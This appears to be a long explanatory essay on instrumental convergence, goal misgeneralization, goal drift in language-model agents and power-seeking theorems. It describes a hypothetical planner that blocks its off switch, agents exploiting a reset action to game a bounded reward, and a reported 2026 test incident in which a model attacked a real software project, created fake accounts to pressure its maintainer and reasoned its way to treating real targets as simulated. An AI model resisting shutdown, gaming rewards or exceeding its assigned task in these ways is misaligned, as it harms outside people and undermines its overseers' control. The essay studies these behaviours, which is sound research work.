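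The second problem depends on whether the laziness is part of the system's goal or added separately. Suppose the system prefers a cell with 23.1 per cent efficiency to one with 23 per cent, but a separate piece of code makes it stop early. The system then has a reason to remove that code. If its target is instead a cell with at least 23 per cent efficiency, a better cell is worth nothing extra, and the system has no such reason to change itself once it has a cell that meets the target. It might still check that the cell reaches 23 per cent, as Bostrom's system does with its paperclips.

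### A regulator that plans

Model predictive control, used in oil refineries and chemical plants since the 1970s, holds a setpoint by planning ahead. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the results of different sequences of actions, up to a point in the future called the horizon. It scores each sequence, for example by summing the squared predicted errors, and rejects any that would break a limit, such as a maximum pressure. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, takes a new measurement and searches again. Unlike the thermostat, it therefore counts as an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

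The room from the previous section loses a tenth of a degree an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The setpoint is still 20 degrees, but the room must now stay between 19 and 21, and the heater can add at most 2.5 degrees an hour. It is 0 degrees outside, and the temperature is forecast to fall to −10 for four hours. At −10, the heater at full power could hold the room at only 15 degrees.

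A controller that responds only to errors keeps the room at 20 until the cold arrives. Even if it then goes straight to full power, the room falls below 19 after a little more than two hours. The planner starts heating about two hours before the cold arrives, brings the room almost to 21, and keeps it above 19 until the cold ends. It does this by moving away from its setpoint to store heat for later. With a setpoint of 19 and limits of 18 and 20, it would still store heat, but about half as much. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, because the planner gathers a resource that is useful for more than one target.

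Nobody worries that such a controller will hoard fuel or guard its power supply, because its model contains temperatures and heat flows but no people or off switch. It can change only the strength of the heater, and it looks only hours ahead. None of these limits comes from the setpoint, so a different setpoint would not remove them. The controller can still do harm, since a bad setpoint in a refinery could start a fire, but it will not find means its engineers did not give it.

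Slime Mold Time Mold cites thermostats, cruise control, satellites and nuclear engineering as evidence that control systems are safe. Model predictive control suggests that these systems owe much of their safety to how little they model and can do. Model predictive control also counts against the view that a search and an explicit objective are enough to make a system dangerous, because it has both.

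### Ten days with an off switch

Suppose engineers now add the householder's off switch to the planner's model, give the planner a way to block the switch, and extend its horizon to ten days. Its target is to keep the room in range on all ten days. Each day there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch the planner off, and the room will then go cold. The planner's chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if it leaves the switch alone, and close to 1 if it blocks the switch. A planner that picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore block the switch.

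This calculation gives the same result whether the room is at 18 degrees or 23. A reactive thermostat cannot make the choice because it has only a reading of the room's present temperature, which cannot represent the possibility that somebody will switch the thermostat off on Thursday.

The planner does not need a reliable way to block the switch. If an attempt fails 60 per cent of the time, and each failure leads the householder to switch the machine off at once, the planner still succeeds 40 per cent of the time, which is better than the 35 per cent it would manage without resisting. The length of the task matters more than the reliability of the method. The coffee example is convincing mainly when somebody is already reaching for the switch. Otherwise, at the same daily rate, the chance that somebody will switch off a coffee robot during a five-minute errand is about 1 in 2,700, so even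 a very small drawback or risk makes resistance a bad plan.

A different target could change the result. If the planner had to keep the room in range only while it was running, being switched off would not count as a failure. But it would have a reason to switch itself off before any cold spell it could not handle. Engineers could also tell it to accept any plan whose chance of success meets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it might leave the switch alone, but with 0.9, only plans that block the switch would qualify.

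*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a loss for a goal-directed agent, whatever its goal. This holds for every utility function that always rises with how fully the agent attains its goal. Diminishing returns to success can therefore shrink the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. In practice, people who can step in sometimes help, for instance when a householder notices that the thermometer is stuck. A planner that accounted for the chance that its thermometer might stick would have a reason to keep the householder involved, though not necessarily to leave the householder in charge of the switch.

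Much of the dispute depends on Ngo's claim that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which pursue power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo calls a goal large in scale when the agent's choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long times. The room planner has a reason to guard one switch for ten days, but it gains little from controlling the national electricity grid, and nothing from controlling it next year.

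The goal of making a million paperclips looks like an exception, since the target is small but the means are not. The means grow because the system acts on any remaining doubt about success, and nothing in its goal counts against further effort. Raising the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.99 is worth a great deal to a planner, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth less than a hundredth of complete success. A planner with even a modest penalty for effort or side effects would stop at that point. But a small final goal includes no such penalty unless somebody adds one, and Ngo expects demand for larger goals. An AI doing a chief executive's work would have to choose its actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades.

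### Objectives with a built-in stopping point

To reduce the incentive for extreme actions, some researchers have proposed giving AI systems bounded or homeostatic objectives, in which too much of something is as bad as too little. When a system has several such objectives, a surplus of one thing cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could follow objectives like these over many steps. The tasks included using a renewable resource without exhausting it, holding one or more quantities near a target, and balancing several goods that each brought diminishing returns. After every step the model received its reward as text, and in the homeostatic tasks the reward fell if a quantity went past its target. The models often did well at first, but some began to push a single quantity up without limit long before their context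 windows were full. This happened both when they had to keep several quantities near their targets and when they had to balance goods that had no upper limit. Giving a model a bounded target therefore does not guarantee that the model will treat it as bounded.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, put the bound into the reward that trained the agent. The agent lived in a small grid, where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. It also had three needs, for exploring, grasping things and opening doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three numbers. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in D, so over a whole episode its rewards added up to

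(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D at the start − D at the end

Because D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot fall below zero, no behaviour could earn more than 0.75 in this way. Solving the task earned the agent up to 1 more, depending on its speed.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Without this action, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs, and with it they solved the task in only 2. In a second, similar environment, they solved it in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent with the reset could still have earned a reward of at least 1.46 by using it once or twice and then solving the task, about twice what it could earn without solving it. In most runs, the standard training algorithm did not reach this strategy and left the agents acting almost at random. When each use of the reset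 carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents solved the task in every run.

The bound limited how much reward the agent could collect, but it did not stop the agent from collecting it in the wrong way, like the nitroglycerin worker who held the thermometer under the cold tap. It also did not make the agent stop acting. When the needs grew quickly, some agents that had no reset action repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, although their total reward was negative. These failures are not evidence that bounded objectives lead agents to seek power, because they came from poor learning, and a better learner would have solved the task.

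*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also bounds the task reward, but it adds four objectives that take priority over the task. In strict order, the agent must defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, have little impact on its surroundings, and only then do its task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective. If the room planner worked like this, it would leave the switch alone and accept its 35 per cent chance. The paper proves that such an agent behaves correctly in a simplified game about an off switch. For longer periods, it proves a limit on how likely the agent is to break one of the rules, if the agent has learned each objective accurately and plans well. The protection comes from the objectives above the task, which the developers would also have to get right.

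### Whether one goal could control every step

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that the agents in these arguments could exist. Heylighen argues that instrumental convergence assumes an agent that chooses every step to serve a single rigid goal, yet is flexible enough to cope with the real world. But no agent could compare every possible sequence of steps, a difficulty that commenters also raised about Wentworth's proposal. Chess alone has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences by Heylighen's count, and outside chess the possibilities are unlimited.

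An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would need a strategy against each one, such as hurricanes, software bugs, termites and nesting birds. It would also have to check how the strategies affected one another, since replacing wood with metal because of termites increases the risk of rust. No amount of computing power would be enough. Heylighen thinks that living things avoid this problem by having a great many values, which draw attention to what matters in each situation and limit one another. On his account, large language models have absorbed such values from human writing and choose each step because it is a plausible way to continue, so a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

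This is a good argument against a perfect optimizer, but instrumental convergence does not require one. Chess programs defeat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. Similarly, the room planner needs to notice only one switch, not remove every possible obstacle. Being unable to foresee what will go wrong can even make general-purpose resources more attractive, which is why travellers take some extra money.

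Heylighen's claim about plausible steps is more useful because it makes a prediction about existing systems. If common sense and ethics filter every step, a model given an ordinary task should not turn to seriously harmful means when acceptable ones fail.

### An assigned task in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw a model do this in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

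In the most serious case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model turned to the outside project after its first attempts at the task failed.

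Somebody else had set the model a small target, which it could have met by returning one piece of data. When its first means failed, it found new ones, as the traveller to Lisbon does during the strike, and some of them involved deceiving a stranger. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model tried to keep itself running or build up resources for later, so the incident supports only part of the instrumental convergence argument. The incident is harder to reconcile with Heylighen's optimism, because an attack is a plausible next step in a hacking exercise, so choosing plausible steps gave little protection.

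The model might be excused if it believed that everything it met was part of the simulation. AISI tested this by replaying the situation in simulated versions of the exercise. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

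Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning often concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express, it never concluded on bad grounds that a target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. If the model had simply confused simulation with reality, it should have made some errors in each direction, and fewer errors when the summary identified the target.

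Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs that started from a particular point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models under similar conditions. All four had the same task, so the assigned target cannot explain the difference. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from several companies, so the problem is not limited to one model.

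AISI studied only cybersecurity exercises, and models may behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. The institute also cautions that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about how the developers trained it.

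## Whether trained networks hold targets that generalise and can be exchanged

A neural network's behaviour in training is weak evidence about its target, because several targets usually fit that behaviour equally well. Researchers learn more by changing the network's surroundings and watching where it goes, much as psychologists did when they spoiled the rats' food. They can also look inside the network for a record of the target. While a network handles an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and some of these may track what the network is heading for. But an activation can track something without affecting behaviour, so the most informative experiment is to change the activation. If the network then heads somewhere else and gets there about as skilfully as before, it has a target that researchers can exchange.

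### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a network can keep its skill in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward.

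The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading here, because an agent that runs right will often bump into a coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent with similar training that got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference could come from the first agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner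 wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a larger area in training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

The CoinRun agent may not even have had a single target. The training method uses two linked parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

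Another of their agents was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This is a small example of what Kokotajlo expects in larger systems, where something useful as a means becomes a target in its own right.

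Langosco and colleagues do not claim that any of these networks searches for plans or represents a goal. Running to the right could be a reflex, like the reflex taxi's turns.

### What training rewards and what it leaves behind

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can leave a wrong target in place even when some levels penalise it. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and the best possible score in each maze is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most a hundredth of a point on average. Real training never finds exactly the best agent, so if it stops within a hundredth of the best score, it may produce the agent that always goes to the corner. The proof shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, making two levels in a hundred penalise the wrong target was enough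 to help a great deal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels chosen for regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has its largest regret in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so selecting for high regret keeps supplying such mazes. They prove that an agent within a small margin of the best by this standard falls short by no more than that margin on any later mixture of the same levels. Existing methods only approximate this ideal. In their experiments, these methods produced the wrong target less often than ordinary training, but did not eliminate it. The method also requires designers who can build the unusual levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

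Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of changing an agent's target partway through training. They trained 12 agents to find one object each in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent to find a second object, for 108 agents in all. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had shapes or colours the agent had never seen.

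These choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent's choice between two objects depended only on the difference between their scores. On this assumption, if an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, it should pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the rest.

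After the second round of training, agents still favoured features of their first object even when the second round rewarded something else, so the new target did not simply replace the old one. A feature that had already earned rewards also hindered the learning of new ones. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably. By contrast, a thermostat turned from 18 to 20 degrees is no longer affected by its earlier setting.

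Shape usually influenced the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young can predict a good deal about their small networks from their training history, but these conflicting results suggest that such predictions may not carry over to a different set-up.

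### Moving the cheese from inside

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most direct attempts to find a target inside a network and change it. It mainly studies one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained with the cheese always somewhere in a five-by-five square of cells in the top right corner. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. Three measures of distance predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would do so. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps along the path, so nearby cheese seemed to draw the agent even when a wall was in the way.

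About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

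They then raised a single activation in one channel, one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network. This often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese, though it did not work for every location. To measure how well the agent could be steered to a square, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the way there, which suits probabilities that multiply. Over all the squares of medium-sized mazes, the average was 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn less than 3 per cent of the time. Results varied a lot, however, because squares near the usual route to the top right were much easier targets than squares far from it.

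Part of this shortfall comes from the edit. Putting real cheese on a square drew the agent there more reliably than any change to the channels did, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese that the researchers missed. The rest comes from the network itself, which sometimes ignores real cheese too. Its skill at getting through mazes is tied to the trip it made in training, from the bottom left to the top right. Critics of Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search similarly predicted that a network's shortcuts would suit its old target. The network therefore meets Flint's test of retargetability for only some squares.

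The edit may have misled the network about where the cheese was, as a decoy misleads a missile, without changing its tendency to seek cheese. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. A similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there when added, but no less likely when subtracted. The researchers could therefore make the agent pursue the cheese less or the corner more, but training had already produced both targets, and they did not give the network a third.

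### Rewriting a plan

Researchers have had more success changing a network's means. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes on to marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step on to it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grew from both ends at once, and they improved when the researchers made the agent wait for a few steps before moving.

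Bush and colleagues then wrote a different plan into the network. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When the edit succeeded, the agent worked out the rest of the plan and solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path, made in the last layer, succeeded in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for random patterns of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for random patterns.

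Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a similar network's plan without probes, because individual channels stood for pushes in particular directions. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels that the network solved by 58 per cent. Erasing what the other 37 had stored reduced it by only about 10 per cent. The connections between the channels encode how each push moves a box, so they form part of a world model. They extend a planned path one square at a time, while negative values spread back from obstacles and prune paths that lead nowhere. After the researchers strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4, the network, which had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, solved one of 40 by 40.

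They could also change the agent's next move. Their highest success rate, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that hold only the next move, so it is weaker evidence about plans than the 86 per cent they achieved with the channels for box paths.

These networks come closer to the goal-based taxi than the maze agent does. They construct a route to the marked squares wherever those are, and changing the route doesn't make them less competent. But after Bush and colleagues' edits, the agent still put boxes on marked squares. To show that the target itself can be exchanged, someone would have to make such a network use its planning for something else, such as moving the boxes off those squares.

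### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a target inside a language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a complete map of a grid in text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and the model's own position. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

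On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. The share was 100 per cent on open floors and 67 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model, unlike the CoinRun agent, was not relying on a habit of going in one direction.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model also managed the intermediate goal of fetching the key, and it reached the final goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

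They then trained probes on the model's activations. A linear probe identified the contents of only 39 per cent of squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a small neural network identified 76 per cent. The neural network usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. Another probe, trained to predict the coming moves, got the next move right 42 per cent of the time before the model had written out any reasoning and 66 per cent of the time afterwards. It got all of the next five moves right in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map was harder to decode after reasoning, as if the model had replaced its representation of the whole grid with a decision about the next step.

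Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal picture of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The result is suggestive, but the decoded map was a worse guide to the model's behaviour overall than the real grid. About 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the map. The map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

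A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also compute some of the answer itself. To test whether the model uses the information, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, choosing pairs of grids that called for different moves. Copying the activations of any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whereas copying all the layers at once always did. The second result is unsurprising, because replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it the other grid. The researchers conclude that the information is spread over many layers, and they leave the causal question open. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the maze network's 11 channels in this model.

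### Whether a prompt is a dial

Telling a language model to do something else is a much easier way to redirect it. The model on the grid had no special training for the task and took its target from a paragraph of instructions. Unlike any classical regulator, a language model can be given almost any target that someone can put into words. By Flint's test, changing the prompt also works far better than editing the maze network did, because a new sentence can redirect much of what the model can do.

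A useful target also stays where someone sets it. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a goal set in a prompt stays fixed. Language models ran a simulated investment fund, with either profit or low emissions as the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. The models then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal but never ordered them to change. On a scale from 0 (no drift from the goal) to 1 (complete drift), models given a plain statement of the goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to pursue profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the goal the model's "one and only goal". With that wording, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text.

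Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with several models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds, except in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. They then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several carried on in the wrong direction, and some others named the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. Most of the models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order. Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal once the prompt specified that the budget included shares the fund already held.

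Another of their experiments comes close to changing a setpoint. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

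A thermostat could not fail in this way, because its setpoint and its temperature reading reach the controller separately. A language model receives its goal, the news and the record of its past decisions as one long text, and has to work out what to do next from all of it. Fifteen rounds of buying profitable shares can therefore outweigh a goal stated at the top, because they are also evidence about what the task is. Arike and colleagues likewise found that drift went along with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer. The ability to take a target from any text makes a system flexible, but it also makes it unreliable, because the system may take its target from the wrong part.

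More than one person may also try to set the target. When Menon and colleagues made profit the goal in the system prompt and had a user ask for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models consistently followed the user. How closely a model followed the system prompt in this test was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift elsewhere.

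Training gives agents preferences beyond those in the prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke rules in their system prompts more often over time when their environment pressured them towards a value such as security or privacy. The effect was uneven, which would be odd if the prompt alone determined the target. Drift is also hard to catch as it happens on long tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds up from steps that each look plausible, and proposes training a second agent to detect and correct it.

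In all these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the goal, as a householder sets a thermostat. Developers had also decided, through training, how much weight the model should give a system prompt relative to a user's request. Neither the prompt nor, as far as anyone knows, a developer's decision explains why the model went out of its way to collect the useless key in a maze with no door.

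## Arguments from the range of possible goals and from goal preservation

Nobody has a full list of the targets that training leaves in a language model, whereas a thermostat's setpoint can be read off its dial. One argument about AI risk is meant to work without such a list: if most of the targets a capable system might have would lead it to avoid shutdown, people should expect it to avoid shutdown unless they have a special reason to think otherwise. This argument requires a claim about how likely the different targets are, in addition to a fixed target and an ability to plan.

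### Counting targets

Suppose a household machine can either let the householder switch it off or stay on and hold the bedroom at 18, 20 or 23 degrees. There are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes. "Off" comes first in 6 of the rankings, and one of the three temperatures comes first in the other 18. A machine that always pursues its top outcome therefore stays on for three quarters of the rankings, although staying on has no value in itself in any of them.

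In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general version of this. They consider any decision-making process with a setting, θ, that someone could change. The setting might be a ranking of outcomes, the reward that trains a network, or just a number. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the process ends in an outcome in the set X. In the example, A is the set that contains only "off", and B is the set of three temperatures.

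The process is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the setting, such as swapping the values of "off" and "20 degrees", makes B more likely than A whenever p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ). If n different rearrangements do this, and no two ever lead to the same new setting, then each setting that favours A has n settings of its own that favour B. The theorem is that among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the example, "off" can swap places with any of three temperatures, so n is 3, and the 6 rankings that favour "off" correspond to 18 that do not.

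This condition is looser than Flint's idea of retargetability, which requires a system to pursue its new target as dependably as its old one. A process that ignores its setting and picks one of the four outcomes at random meets Turner and Tadepalli's definition, because it never favours "off". Another of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and picks A only if the number is 1. The theorem is therefore very general and holds even for processes that have no target, world model or ability to plan, so meeting its condition does not by itself show that a system is an ambitious planner.

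In machine learning, the process is usually training and the setting is the reward. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a well-known training algorithm, explores too poorly to produce an agent that leaves the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward cannot retarget it towards the other rooms. With an algorithm that explores better, changing the relative rewards for keys and swords can change whether the agent looks for a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that good enough ones would, under most rewards, produce agents that seek power in the real world. In 2022 they thought this was not yet dangerous because agents could not learn such complex sequences of actions. That reassurance is weaker after the AISI incident, in which a model created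 fake accounts to get its code accepted.

However, the theorem is about the number of possible settings, and developers use only one. If the householder has set the machine to rank "off" first in the evening, it will switch off, and the 18 rankings nobody chose have no effect on it. *The Veto Variable* likewise treats such results as tendencies across possible goals rather than facts about any particular agent. Using the theorem to predict what an actual machine will do requires assuming that its target was selected more or less at random.

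### Objections to the count

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that addition implausible. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had values that favoured robbing her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Yet nobody concludes that the helper was lucky to turn out kind, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values at random. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes a similar point about designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices developers will actually make, and the theorems show at most that developers need to use some judgement.

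Thorstad also objects to how outcomes are counted. The objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move among but never leave. Suppose the household machine has nine dreams available in place of "off", making twelve outcomes in total. One of the three temperatures then comes first in only a quarter of the rankings, so the machine enters Dreamland under most of them. If that is a real prediction, engineers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead regard the nine dreams as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, even in the original case, where a temperature came first in three quarters of the rankings.

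The second answer seems right, and it weakens the counting argument. If the machine regards the three temperatures as nearly the same and always ranks them next to each other, "off" comes first in half of the possible rankings. A defender could count only the features that developers reward, such as keys and swords, rather than arbitrary states. This is more realistic but gives weaker results, because a single swap guarantees only that at least as many settings favour B as favour A.

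In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random, and finds that little follows about which actions she will prefer. In Gallow's model, how much Sia wants one possible world is independent of how much she wants any other. A world includes the way it came about, so Sia can care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. In any one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. Many desires give her no reason to gather resources. If she only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop new technology would delay her.

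Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. The first bias comes from averaging. An action that leads to one outcome for certain is as good as that outcome, which may be very good or very bad. An action that might lead to any of four equally likely outcomes is as good as their average, which on Gallow's assumptions varies only half as much and is therefore less often the best available. The effect is modest. In one illustration with three actions, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most favoured and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least favoured. The biases can also oppose each other, because an action that keeps more choices open may leave more to chance. Gallow told a commenter on a draft that he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger in the commenter's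 example.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original idea with an argument that relies much less on counting. Suppose the household machine can stay on now and still switch itself off later. Staying on then gives it access to all four outcomes, while letting the householder switch it off gives it only one of them. Under 18 of the rankings it does better by staying on, and under the other 6 it does equally well either way. Tarsney defines one kind of power as having every prospect that the alternative offers and others besides, and proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Some resources, such as money, may extend an agent's prospects in every direction. If so, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will choose them, and will even take a small enough risk to get them.

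Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely related so neatly, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Gallow's point about routes also applies here, since switching off at midnight after ignoring the householder is not the same outcome as switching off when asked. Tarsney shows that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power, however power is defined, without some information about its goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which may be why the argument sounds more convincing about a superintelligence than about a robot fetching milk.

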